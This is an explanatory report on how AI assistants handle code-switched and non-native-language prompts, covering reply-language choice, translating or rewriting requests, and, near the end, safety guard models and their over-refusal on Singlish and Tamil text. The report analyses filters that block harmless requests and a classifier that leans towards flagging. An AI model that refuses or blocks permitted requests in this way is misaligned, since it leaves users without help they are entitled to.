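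An assistant can understand a mixed-language question and still answer it wrongly if its search returns the wrong documents. Many assistants search the web or a company's documents before answering, often with an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors and looks for similar ones. *Code-Switching Information Retrieval* (2026) found that mixed-language text could lower performance by up to 27% on a set of 11 tasks for such models, and that expanding a model's vocabulary did not fully solve the problem.

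## Switching languages in conversation and choosing the language of the reply

An assistant that understands a mixed-language message still has to choose a language for its reply, and users rarely name one. In *OLA*, Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026) looked at 335 ChatGPT conversations that mixed Korean and English. Users specified the language of the answer in only 45 of them, and many of those were translation requests.

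### How people switch when they chat

Bush and colleagues observed 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba who use up to four languages in daily life: Dutch, English, Spanish and Papiamentu/o, a Creole that the two islands spell differently. Each student had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, one about university life and one about local food and traditions. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.5 for 18 students and on Llama 4 Maverick for the other 24.

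English was the main language in both conversations. Two-thirds of the students said they mostly use English with AI, although most speak Papiamentu/o with family and friends. Only 13 messages, about 3% of the total, mixed languages. Switching languages between messages was more common. Between 28% and 67% of students did it at least once, depending on the conversation and the model.

When the topic changed to local culture, Papiamentu/o and Spanish rose from 15% to 24% of messages. Almost all the increase came from students who talked to GPT-5.5, whose share rose from 3% to 22%. The Llama group stayed at about 24%, and only the GPT group's increase was statistically significant. Each student's model depended on the session they attended, so the two groups may have had different habits.

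The conversation about culture always came second, so students may have used more Papiamentu/o because they had got used to the chatbot. The chatbot also opened both conversations in English, which probably encouraged replies in English. In a comparison group of 20 international students, English similarly fell from 99% to 87% of messages, but they had the conversations in the same order.

Between 89% and 97% of switches came just after the chatbot had asked a new question. But the chatbot had instructions to end every message with a question, so this figure does little to explain why people switch. In one of the rarer, more informative cases, a student wrote about favourite snacks in Papiamentu, got a follow-up question in Spanish and answered, "Speak Papiamentu!" In another, a student wrote two words in Dutch, got a reply that mixed Dutch and Papiamentu, and switched to English to say that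 they hadn't understood.

The students also rated two statements from 1 to 5. The statement that they felt more comfortable switching languages with a chatbot than with a person averaged 2.93, and the reverse averaged 3.33. People who agree with one statement should disagree with the other, but the two sets of answers were almost unrelated. The survey therefore gives no good evidence that the students were more comfortable switching languages with one than with the other.

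Students who were more familiar with AI switched less. Bush and colleagues suggest that these students may have learned to expect better answers in English. If so, people may switch less now than they would with an assistant that worked equally well in all their languages.

### Cues to the right language

An explicit request is the clearest sign of which language to reply in, and it should still apply when the user switches languages. Someone practising Spanish, for example, may ask for answers in Spanish and then write the next question in English. Without such a request, the language of the latest message is usually the best guide. But "OK" or a pasted error message is weak evidence of which language the user wants to read, and the earlier conversation can help.

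If a single sentence mixes languages, the matrix language is a reasonable choice. A message may also combine an instruction in one language with a text in another, and then the right choice depends on the task. Suppose a Korean speaker pastes in an English email and adds an instruction in Korean:

| Korean instruction | Language of the output |
|---|---|
| Summarise this email | Korean |
| Explain the last paragraph | Korean |
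| Make this email more polite | English |
| Write a reply to this email | English |
| Correct my mistakes and explain them | English for the corrected email, Korean for the explanation |

Oh and colleagues propose a rule that fits these cases. The reply should be in the language of the instruction when the task is to understand a text, and in the language of the text when the task is to edit or continue it.

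The rule works because it usually identifies who will read the output. A summary is normally for the user, and a polished email is for its recipient. But if the Korean speaker wants a summary to forward to a colleague in London, it should be in English. A Korean request for a new email to a British client may contain no English, in which case the only reason to write in English is that the client will read the email. The tenant's email should be in a language the landlord reads, whichever language the tenant uses to ask for it.

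### What people expect and what models do

Oh and colleagues built a benchmark of Korean–English prompts to test how well models infer the language expected in the reply. For the simpler prompts, they used GPT-4o to replace nouns in a sentence with nouns from the other language, as in "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트 before the main 운동?" (The Korean words mean "warm-up set" and "exercise".) The more complex prompts paired an instruction in one language with a text in the other.

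Three native English speakers and three native Korean speakers imagined having written each prompt and chose the language they would expect in reply. The researchers kept the prompts on which at least two speakers agreed. For over 90% of these, the speakers said a reply in the wrong language would at least make them specify the language next time.

Models almost always answered Korean sentences containing English nouns in Korean, as people expected. They did much worse on English sentences containing Korean nouns. The table shows how often they answered these in English, first without guidance, then with a written set of rules for choosing the language, and finally with the rules and four examples:

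| Model | No guidance | Rules | Rules and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.7% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.4% | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| EXAONE 4 | 52.3% | 45.7% | 48.5% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 57.4% | 34.1% | 38.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 75.2% | 26.0% | 2.7% |

The rules nearly solved the problem for Gemini and made it much worse for Qwen, so instructions that work for one model may not work for another. All five models used the right language almost every time when the prompt named it, which suggests that they could write the answer in English but failed to infer that they should.

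Asking the models to choose a language before answering didn't reliably help either. More than 92% of the replies were in the language the model had chosen, so most of the errors came from choosing the wrong language.

The models were more likely to reply in Korean when a prompt contained more Korean characters or ended with a Korean word, as the question about warm-up sets does. GPT-5.1 replied in English to only 17% of English sentences containing Indonesian nouns and 9% of those containing Chinese nouns. Indonesian uses Latin letters, so unfamiliar script can't fully explain why models switch away from English. Native speakers had not checked which reply language people would expect for those two language pairs.

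A Korean answer to the warm-up question could make sense, since someone who puts Korean nouns into an English sentence can read some Korean and may prefer it. The annotators disagreed, but they were six people from one institution judging sentences that a program had mixed. People who write such sentences themselves might have different expectations. The instruction-and-text prompts are closer to common requests, and the models answered them in the expected language only 58% to 68% of the time.

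A reply that starts in the right language can slip into another partway through. In one Korean answer, OLMo put Cyrillic letters into the word for "colonialism". *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* reports that small groups of neurons help a model keep track of the language it should be using, so they are one place to look for the cause of such slips.

### Training a model to choose

Oh and colleagues also gave OLMo 3.1 extra preference training. They made 1,079 training examples, each with a mixed-language prompt and two answers the model had written, one in the prompt's matrix language and one in the other language. If the model never produced an answer in the right language, the researchers told it which language to use, then left that instruction out of the training example.

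The method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In the simplified version used here, training reduces this quantity for each example:

loss = −log σ(β × [log p(preferred answer) − log p(rejected answer)])

p is the probability the model gives to an answer given the prompt, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is large when the model favours the wrong-language answer and shrinks as the model shifts towards the right-language one. The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the difference in probability affects the loss.

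After training, OLMo replied in English to 66.3% of English sentences containing Korean nouns, up from 57.4%. (The paper's text gives 62.1% and 54.3%, a gain of about the same size.) Its share of English replies to English sentences containing Chinese nouns also rose, from 32% to almost half, even though the training examples included no Chinese.

The results for instructions paired with texts were mixed. OLMo improved from 77.8% to 84.0% when the instruction was in Korean and the text in English, but fell from 47.9% to 43.8% when the instruction was in English and the text in Korean. None of the training examples had taught it to distinguish an instruction from the text it refers to. Oh and colleagues conclude that models choose the wrong language mainly because of insufficient training rather than a basic limitation. The gains support this, but a third of the English sentences with Korean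 nouns still got Korean answers.

### When the user changes language mid-conversation

Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026), in *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, tested what happens when a whole message is in a new language. They translated 182 English conversations into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic with Google Translate, and had GPT-4o-mini correct the results. The conversations had between 3 and 19 turns, and only the user's last message changed language. The table shows how often each model replied in the language of that message:

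| Model | Switch from English | Switch to English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.3% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.3% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.1% | 7.7% |
| Command R+ | 89.3% | 0.8% |

So if someone chatted in Spanish and then asked a question in English, GPT-5 nearly always answered in English, while Claude Opus 4.5 nearly always continued in Spanish. Gemini followed the switch 82% of the time in the shortest conversations and 61% in the longest.

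Kim and colleagues call Claude's behaviour "context-anchoring", meaning it keeps to the established language. But Claude didn't stay in English when the user switched to Spanish. It also followed 81% of switches from Spanish to Arabic but only 19% from Arabic to Spanish. Claude's choice seems to depend on the languages involved as well as on which one came first.

The language of the reply had little effect on its quality. The tasks required a model to remember details or instructions from earlier in the conversation. For four of the five models, accuracy after a switch to English differed by less than 3 points from accuracy in conversations entirely in the other language. GPT-5 fell from 58.7% to 52.5%, which may be more than random variation. Claude stayed about as accurate while replying in the language the user had just stopped using, so misunderstanding the new message is unlikely to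 be why it kept using that language.

Telling the models to "Always respond in the language of the user's most recent message" made almost no difference. Claude followed 7.1% of switches to English with the instruction and 7.7% without it. Developers describe a similar problem in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. One reports that a voice model always followed users from English into Spanish but almost never followed them back into English, whatever the instructions said. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer versions may behave differently.

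### Should the reply follow the latest message?

If an assistant replies in the language of the latest message, users can choose the language by writing in it. This suits people like the students in Curaçao and Aruba, who switched between English and Papiamentu/o as they talked about food. An assistant that fixes the language after the first message holds users to an early choice, which in that study may have been a polite response to the chatbot's English greeting.

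An assistant also has good reasons to keep to the established language. A user may paste in an English question from a form, or use English for a technical point because the terms are easier to find, without wanting the answer in English. Many people can write a short question in a second language but would struggle to follow a long explanation in it.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the right behaviour depends on whether the user switched deliberately, but they didn't ask users which policy they prefer. Until someone does, replying in the new language seems the better default when a user writes a complete message in it. Users who dislike this can say so once, and the assistant should remember. If the assistant keeps to the old language, everyone who switches deliberately has to ask for a change that their message already showed they wanted. Very short messages, pasted text and standing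 requests about language should be exceptions.

The policy is harder to apply when the new language is one the model writes badly. Bush and colleagues point out that students turned to Papiamentu/o when discussing their own culture, so they would get the weakest support on the subject they knew best. Answering in Spanish without asking would avoid some errors, but it would take the choice away from the user. Bush and colleagues cite research by Choi, Lee and Lee (2023) in which multilingual users wanted to know which languages an assistant could handle. The assistant could let the user decide by briefly warning them about quality and offering another language.

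The assistant may have to choose a script too. Bush and colleagues told their chatbot to use a language's native script even if the user typed it in Latin letters. Some people who type Hindi in Latin letters will find that helpful, but others may read Latin letters more easily. The study didn't test which script they prefer.

### Should the assistant mix languages itself?

In *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (Geckt, Fricke and Wintner, 2025), people played a map game with a GPT-4 chatbot. One player described a route past landmarks, and the other drew it. The participants lived in the US and said they were fluent in Spanish, though about 69% considered it their second or weaker language.

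In one experiment, a program changed the language of whole chatbot messages. When it did this at random, participants found communication harder and rated their enjoyment at 70 out of 100, compared with 84 when the messages were left unchanged. There was no such effect when the chatbot always replied in the other language from the one the participant had just used, perhaps because the switching was predictable. The researchers suggest that some people may even have found this cooperative, as if each side were making an effort to use the other's language.

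In another experiment, the chatbot wrote in Spanish and the program replaced some nouns with English ones. Spanish–English bilinguals often say "el spoon", with the masculine article, although the Spanish word for spoon is feminine. They hardly ever make the opposite mismatch, as in "la fork". The program produced the common pattern for some participants and the rare one for others. A further group saw English versions of both masculine and feminine nouns, with articles that matched the Spanish words:

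| Chatbot's messages | Enjoyment | Difficulty understanding or communicating |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish only | 86.0 | Baseline |
| "El spoon" pattern | 84.1 | Easier to understand |
| Articles matching the Spanish nouns | 77.9 | No significant difference |
| "La fork" pattern | 74.7 | Harder to communicate |

People who saw the "el spoon" pattern also drew or described routes more accurately than those who saw only Spanish. According to the paper's abstract, random switching and "la fork" made people less successful, but their routes and times were not significantly worse than with unaltered messages. The evidence that bad mixing annoys people is therefore stronger than the evidence that it stops them from completing a task.

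Grammar alone may not explain the benefit of "el spoon". English nouns probably helped participants whose Spanish was weaker, and the "el spoon" and "la fork" versions translated different nouns. People enjoyed the version with matching articles less than plain Spanish, even though it contained about twice as many English nouns as the other two mixed versions.

Models don't yet mix languages reliably. *German-English Code-Switching in Large Language Models* (2026) found that people rated GPT-4o's mixed text as more natural than Llama 3.3's, and that GPT-4o switched more conservatively. *Do LLMs model human linguistic variation?* (2026) reports that models can't reliably predict whether native speakers will prefer a Hindi or an English verb in a mixed sentence. A mixture that sounds natural to users from one bilingual community may also sound wrong to users from another.

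Bush and colleagues cite earlier research in which multilingual users preferred chatbots that mix languages. They also cite Choi and colleagues, who found that users cared more about having their own mixed messages understood. An assistant can understand mixed messages and still reply in one language. It can keep names and terms the user has already used, such as "deposit" in the tenant's Spanish message, and mix more freely if the user asks.

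An assistant that mixes languages also changes how people write to it. Participants in the map game produced 17 mixed noun phrases when the chatbot wrote plain Spanish, but 103 and 110 with two of the mixed versions. When the chatbot used phrases like "la fork", they produced 58, and five people copied the odd pattern.

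## Translating or rewriting a request before answering it

If models do best with fluent English, one remedy is to give them fluent English. Users can translate a message before sending it, or the assistant's software can translate it and then translate the answer back. If the message is already in English, the software can correct it first. All of these can make a request easier for the model to read, but they can also change what it asks for:

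| Method | What the model receives | What can be lost | Who can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| User translates first | Only the English translation | Ambiguity, tone, clues to the user's country | The user, if they read English well enough |
| System translates into English and back | English, sometimes with the original | The same things, with a second chance of error in the answer | The system, if it keeps the original |
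| System corrects the user's English | The corrected request | Deliberate wording, unusual terms, errors the user is asking about | The user, if the system shows the correction |

### A fluent mistake

Suppose the tenant writes in Spanish (another made-up example): "El casero habló con mi hermana y dice que tiene que pagar la limpieza. ¿Me ayudas a contestarle?" The landlord has said that the tenant's sister must pay for cleaning, and the tenant wants help with a reply. Spanish often leaves out subject pronouns, so *tiene que pagar* can mean "he has to pay" or "she has to pay". English needs a pronoun, and a translation system might choose the wrong one:

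"The landlord spoke to my sister and says he has to pay for the cleaning. Can you help me reply to him?"

An assistant will probably write a friendly note thanking the landlord for covering the cost. The Spanish allows both readings, but an assistant that doesn't see it has no reason to ask which one the user meant.

A learner writing in English might produce "The landlord spoke with my sister and says that has to pay the cleaning." The missing pronoun is an obvious error that shows the assistant where the meaning is unclear. The assistant can ask who has to pay, or infer that the landlord probably wants the sister to. The translation system has filled the same gap with a guess, and nothing in its output shows that it guessed.

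Translating the English back into Spanish, a common way to check a translation, wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because "He has to pay" would probably become *tiene que pagar*, just as the tenant wrote it.

### What gets lost

Professional translators make mistakes of this kind too. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined 250 English maths problems that professionals had translated into ten languages for a widely used test. In German, a question about how many girls are not in the girl scouts was missing the word "not". "Round to the nearest dollar" had become "round up", and "5 less" had become "5 times less". The German is fluent, but these errors change the calculation. In another problem, "Tuesday" had become "Thursday", but most models still inferred the intended meaning.

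These errors had made models look worse at other languages than they were. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Reading French number formats correctly raised the French score by 10 points, and correcting the questions raised it by another 8.4. The 8.4-point gain may be slightly overstated, because Peter and colleagues mainly looked for errors in questions that strong models had failed, and they also reworded some ambiguous questions.

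Politeness and idioms can change as well. Spanish has a formal and an informal "you", but English has only one. If the tenant pastes in a formal draft, the English version doesn't show which "you" it used, so a system that translates the answer back may choose the wrong one. If the tenant complains that the landlord *me está tomando el pelo*, the obvious English idiom is "is pulling my leg". That suggests a harmless joke, but the tenant means the landlord is treating them like a fool.

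A translator that is weak in the user's language may mistranslate technical terms, a risk *NatLan* (2024) warns about in models that translate questions for themselves. Models that reason in English also translate the question, even without a separate translation step. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025), Saji, Dabre and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to examine the maths problems that the model QwQ-32B got wrong while reasoning in English. GPT-4o-mini attributed 77% of the wrong answers in languages with little training data to translation, compared with 30% in languages with plenty. Reasoning in English still gave more correct answers overall than reasoning in the language of the question.

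### Answering directly or translating first

Translation helps most when the model knows the user's language poorly. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, maths problems in ten languages. GPT-4.1 translated either all the problems or only those that a detector predicted the model had misunderstood. These are some of the accuracies:

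| Language | No translation | All translated | Translated when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.5% | 96.0% | 96.3% |
| Spanish | 93.9% | 93.3% | 94.4% |
| Bengali | 83.2% | 90.4% | 86.7% |
| Telugu | 69.9% | 80.5% | 77.1% |
| Swahili | 29.3% | 85.3% | 81.3% |
| Average of all ten | 81.1% | 89.4% | 88.0% |

Translation made almost no difference to the Spanish score but nearly tripled the Swahili one, so the model could do the maths but couldn't read the Swahili questions. Replacing GPT-4.1's translation with the test's own English version raised the Telugu score further, to 87.7%. Some of that difference comes from GPT-4.1's translation mistakes, and some may come from mistakes in the Telugu questions.

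Translating a request helps less when the model already handles the original language well. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), GPT-5 answered 93.2% of medical questions correctly in English, 92.3% in Spanish, 89.5% in Swahili and 53.3% in Wolof. A perfect English translation would therefore raise accuracy by about one point for Spanish, but perhaps 40 for Wolof. The translator would need to handle Wolof better than GPT-5 does, or the English version could contain the same misunderstandings. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 79.1% in Wolof, might be a better choice.

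The gap is small for some newer models. On one of the medical tests in *HealMed* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 92.0% in English, 97.3% in Swahili and 88.0% in Zulu. The scores appear to be based on only 75 items per language, so differences of a few points mean little.

How much English helps also depends on the task. *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (2026) tested whether models could choose and operate software tools. On many tasks where they were 80–90% accurate with English requests, they were 40–60% accurate with Arabic ones. But for classifying Arabic posts about mental health, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (2025) found no clear advantage for either the original posts or Google's English translations. The originals gave better results in 14 comparisons and the translations in 12, with 14 ties.

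### Questions about local life

Translating a request can hide where the user lives, and some answers depend on the user's location. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,610 difficult questions about everyday situations in 51 countries and regions. The best setup, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, answered 44.5% correctly.

The questions were deliberately written without naming the country they were about, so models had to infer it from clues such as vocabulary and local institutions. A Spanish speaker who calls a flat a *piso* is probably from Spain, while one who says *departamento* is more likely to be from Latin America. Translating either word as "flat" removes the clue, and an assistant might then explain British tenancy law to someone in Madrid.

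*CARE* (2025) found that models generally answered questions about a culture better in that culture's language than in English translation, most clearly in Chinese. Web searches in the local language found better information about people, places and literature, but English searches were better for everyday customs, perhaps because locals rarely write down what everyone around them knows. But in *MSQA* (2026), translating locally written factual questions into English brought modest gains.

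### Translating only part of the prompt

A system can also translate the instructions and leave the user's text alone. *Native vs Non-Native Language Prompting* (Kmainasi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this approach, tested three models on 11 tasks, with and without worked examples. The text that the model had to classify stayed in Arabic in all 198 experiments, so the study did not test translating users' messages. The researchers varied only the language of the instructions and of the labels, such as "spam" and "not spam".

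English instructions with English labels worked best on average, followed by Arabic instructions with English labels, and then Arabic for both. Even Jais, a model built for Arabic, did best with English instructions. The differences were minimal for GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study. These results can help developers write instructions for an Arabic service, but they don't show that Arabic speakers should write their own requests in English.

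In *Beyond English*, Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025) tested up to 24 combinations of translated and untranslated parts for each task in 35 languages, using models from 2023 or earlier. The best combination usually beat translating everything or nothing. That comparison is biased towards partial translation, because the best of 24 attempts on 250 examples will include some luck. A more reliable finding is that the source text should often stay in its own language when the answer has to quote it. For example, if the tenant asks which clause of a Spanish contract mentions the deposit, an English paraphrase of the clause is of little use.

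Newer models can benefit from seeing both versions, but not always. Mitra and Agrawal (2026), in *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, gave two small models questions in the original language, in English, or in both. For Urdu and Yoruba, Qwen3-4B got these results:

| Test | Original only | English only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 46.0% | 85.4% | 81.7% |
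| Exam questions | 28.6% | 35.9% | 44.6% |

Giving the model both versions improved its results on the exam questions but slightly hurt its reading comprehension, perhaps because it had to process a whole passage twice. Llama 3.1 8B scored about 44% on the reading test in all three conditions, which is hard to explain because Qwen did much better with the English text.

### Teaching a model when to ask for a translation

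Translating only some requests requires a way to tell which ones need it, and asking the model isn't enough. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, found that models often gave a confident answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning about what the question meant. When they asked Qwen3-4B whether it had understood each question and translated the ones it reported not understanding, average accuracy on four maths and science tests rose only from 44.9% to 47.0%.

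They then trained the model to request translations itself. For each training question, it made four attempts with an English version and four without. Translation counted as useful if it produced at least two more correct answers. The model then earned these rewards as it practised:

- 1.1 for a correct answer after a useful translation
- 1 for a correct answer without translation
- 0.9 for a correct answer after an unnecessary translation
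- 0 for a wrong answer

After training, accuracy rose to 54.4% with 20% of questions translated, close to the 55.4% from translating everything. Each question cost less than half as much, partly because the model's reasoning was also shorter. On the easiest maths test, accuracy in Zulu rose from 8.0% to 87.2%, although the training included no Zulu. Accuracy in Yoruba reached 56.3%, well below the 78.4% from translating every question, so the model still failed to request many translations it needed.

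During training, the translator always returned the correct English question, so the model learned when it needed a translation but had no chance to learn that a translation can be wrong. Given "he has to pay for the cleaning", it would probably treat the pronoun as correct.

### Correcting imperfect English

Models are now good at correcting learners' writing. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026), a version of GPT-4o trained for the task preserved meaning well. When its corrections differed from the reference corrections, about 74% were judged to be at least as good. But correcting a request well doesn't necessarily lead to a better answer. Few experiments test this on requests from second-language writers, so most of the evidence comes from typos, dialects and transcripts.

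*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested several ways to repair questions with two kinds of typo, using Llama 3.1 8B. On 100 yes-or-no questions, typos cut the number of correct answers from 83 to 73. A spellchecker recovered about three of those ten answers with one kind of typo but lost one more with the other. On maths problems, it gained about two correct answers with one kind and lost about four with the other.

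When the model repaired the yes-or-no questions itself, it lost about 60 more correct answers. Guessing would have scored about 50, so many replies probably weren't in a form that the scoring program recognised. A much larger model recovered the whole loss in one of the four tests and nothing in the other three.

Spellcheckers can introduce new errors by replacing a term they don't know with a common word. *Robustness of Prompting* (2025) found that a dictionary-based corrector sometimes left a model less accurate than no correction. Corrections that used the context worked better.

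Cleaning up a request helps more when the text is less like the model's training data. *ViDia2Std* (2026) converted Vietnamese dialects into standard Vietnamese before a model classified each sentence as positive or negative. Accuracy rose from 51% to 62%, although the model's answers for about 5% of sentences went from right to wrong. In *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts* (2025), spelling and spacing errors in Hausa lowered GPT-5.4's exam score from 79% to 74%. Automatic correction raised the score to 76% but recovered none of the loss in maths.

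Rewriting a request may not help stronger models. *Clarify, Then Focus* (2026) had nine models analyse 66 call transcripts, first in their original form and then rewritten as clear statements. On a scale from 0 to 1, GLM-4.7 Flash, a weak model, improved its score from 0.45 to 0.58. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 0.82 to 0.86, while Qwen3 32B fell from 0.70 to 0.63. Transcripts are messier than most prompts, and 66 calls is a small sample, but the mixed results fit Schmidtová and colleagues' finding that imperfect phrasing sometimes does no harm.

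Correcting the grammar also can't supply missing content or structure, which Zhou and colleagues linked to weaker answers. A system that tries to add these has to guess what the user wants. *WeFair* (2026) gives an example from video search, in which a user types "crepe cake" to find videos of people eating it. Adding "how to make" changes the task, and adding "dairy-free" invents a requirement. Both rewrites are fluent and on topic, so checking only for fluency and relevance would miss the mistakes.

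### When the error is the point

Some users want the assistant to see their mistakes. A learner might ask, "Is it correct to say 'I am waiting since two months'?" A system that corrects prompts automatically might change this to, "Is it correct to say 'I have been waiting for two months'?" The assistant would then answer yes, and the learner would go on making the mistake.

When a teacher asks an assistant to mark an essay, it can help to translate the instructions but not the essay. In *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (2025), ChatGPT performed best when the instructions were in English and the essays were left in Arabic, though the comparison used only three essay questions. A fluent translation would also hide the errors that the teacher wants marked.

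A system should also leave quotations, names, code and error messages as they are. Telling a model to preserve the user's writing only partly protects it. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that telling models to keep the writer's voice while revising personal stories reduced their changes to the style by about a third.

### Practical choices

A system that translates should keep the original beside the English version, so that the model can check a doubtful pronoun or term. Mitra and Agrawal's reading results show that this can lower accuracy somewhat, so developers should test it on their own tasks. For long documents, they could give the model the translation and let it look up the original when something is unclear. Someone who translates their own message can paste in both versions, or send only the original if the assistant handles their language well.

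If a rewrite could change the meaning of a request, the system should show it to the user in a language they read easily. The version shown should name the people involved instead of translating the English back word for word. A Spanish message saying "Your landlord says that he will pay for the cleaning" would reveal the mistake in the tenant's request. *Conversational User-AI Intervention* (2025) describes a rewriter that lists the assumptions behind each change, and those assumptions are the most useful part to show.

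The same rewriter first decides whether a prompt needs no changes, some or many. Prompts in a widely used language will often need none if the model is strong. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests another way to decide. It found a signal of typos in models' internal activity and used it to give only the affected questions extra step-by-step reasoning. This recovered much of the accuracy lost to typos without changing the user's text.

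## Safety filters and refusals for non-native and mixed-language prompts

Safety filters block some requests, and assistants refuse others. Suppose the tenant wants to photograph the flat before moving out and writes, "How can I shoot the landlord's flat so he cannot blame me after?" A patient reader would understand this, but a system that reacts to "shoot" might treat it as a threat. A dangerous request may also get through because the system doesn't recognise it in an unfamiliar language or spelling.

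### Two checks and two kinds of error

Many AI services make safety decisions in two places. A guard model, a separate classifier, labels a prompt as safe or unsafe before the assistant answers, and can also check the answer. The assistant itself has learned in training to refuse certain requests. A developer can replace the guard model without changing the assistant, but changing what the assistant refuses usually takes more training.

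Either one can miss a harmful request or stop a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. Suppose a guard model checks 100 prompts, of which 20 are harmful (the numbers are invented):

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful prompts | 15 | 5 |
| 80 harmless prompts | 8 | 72 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the model blocks, here 15 / 20, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it blocks, 8 / 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of blocked prompts that really are harmful, 15 / 23, or about 65%. F1 combines precision and recall:

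F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This guard model's F1 is about 0.70. Many papers report only F1, which depends heavily on how many of the test prompts are harmful. A filter that blocked all 100 prompts would score 0.33 here, where 20 are harmful, but 0.87 if 77 were harmful.

### Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil

*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces RabakBench, a test set for Singapore. It starts from Singlish, an English-based creole with words from Malay, Tamil and Hokkien. Many speakers grew up with Singlish, so it isn't learner English, but it differs from the standard English that guard models are mostly trained on.

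The researchers collected comments from local web forums, turned some into chatbot requests and added texts that existing guard models had misclassified. A reviewer removed generated texts that made no sense or didn't sound local. Six people fluent in Singlish labelled 50 examples for six types of harm, such as insults and self-harm. The three language models that agreed most with these people then labelled all 1,341 texts by majority vote. The models' agreement with the human labels averaged 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

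Professionals chose or wrote 20 example translations for each of the other languages, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. GPT-4o mini used these examples to translate the rest. Speakers rated a sample of its translations out of 5, and the averages were 4.09 for Malay, 3.83 for Chinese and 2.49 for Tamil.

Chua and colleagues tested 13 guard models. These are the F1 scores of six of them, out of 100:

| Guard model | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
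|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| DuoGuard 0.5B | 42.3 | 58.2 | 36.2 | 43.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |

WildGuard did well in Singlish but must have missed nearly all the harmful Tamil texts to score 2.3. Translation may explain some of the low Tamil scores. Each translation kept the label of the Singlish original, so if an insult disappeared in translation, a guard model that correctly classified the Tamil text as safe would be marked wrong. A guard model can also score low because it uses a narrower definition of harm than RabakBench. The benchmark's labelling instructions count swearing about a long queue as unsafe, but few people would want an assistant to refuse a request because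 of that.

The high scores are also hard to interpret. Because 76.6% of the texts are unsafe, a filter that blocked everything would get an F1 score of 86.8, higher than any model in the table. Qwen3Guard may be good at recognising harm in Tamil, or it may flag a lot of Tamil text whether or not it is harmful, and F1 alone can't distinguish between the two.

Chua and colleagues argue that guard models also flag harmless Singlish. Their example is "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is Singapore's metro), which they describe as a common expression of frustration that most guard models flag as self-harm. But their own labelling instructions use a sentence with the same phrase as an example of suicidal thoughts. The paper reports no false-positive rates, so it doesn't show how often harmless Singlish gets blocked.

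### A filter trained on local text

*LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model that some of the same researchers built for Singapore. An OpenAI embedding model converts each text into a vector, and a small network uses the vector to estimate the probability that the text is unsafe and the probability of each of six types of harm. Only the small network needs training, which takes less than two minutes on an ordinary processor. The training set had 26,207 texts, more than three-quarters of them comments from Singaporean forums.

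LionGuard 2 scored an F1 of 88.1 on RabakBench's Singlish texts, compared with 69.6 for the next-best system in the paper, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. In Tamil it scored 66.6, behind Google's Model Armor at 73.4. It probably led in Singlish partly because the three language models that labelled RabakBench also labelled LionGuard 2's training data, so it learned the same idea of harm that the test uses.

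The team's comparison of training data is more useful to other developers. The classifier had an average F1 of 80.3 when trained only on Singaporean comments, 45.3 when trained only on public English data, and 81.5 when trained on both. A version trained on Singlish alone scored 50.9 on RabakBench's Tamil texts, but adding machine translations of the training data into Malay and Tamil lowered this to 23.1. Tan and colleagues suspect that the translation model softened the harmful texts or misunderstood them.

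Tan and colleagues also tested text with random changes to letters, capitals and punctuation. LionGuard 2's F1 on Singlish fell only from 87.1 to 85.6, while OpenAI's moderation system fell from 64.0 to 52.2. An earlier version of LionGuard improved from 58.4 to 64.2. Random errors don't make text easier to understand, so the older model probably began flagging more texts of every kind, which raises F1 when most of them are harmful. LionGuard 2 could also have flagged more harmless text, but this can't be determined from F1 alone, and the paper doesn't give separate error rates.

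LionGuard 2's overall output labelled 10% of the Singlish texts "unsafe" when none of its six specific outputs did. The researchers call this mismatch conservative because it errs towards catching harm. Some of those texts may well be harmful, but if the service blocks a harmless one, it can't tell the user why.

### Changing only the script

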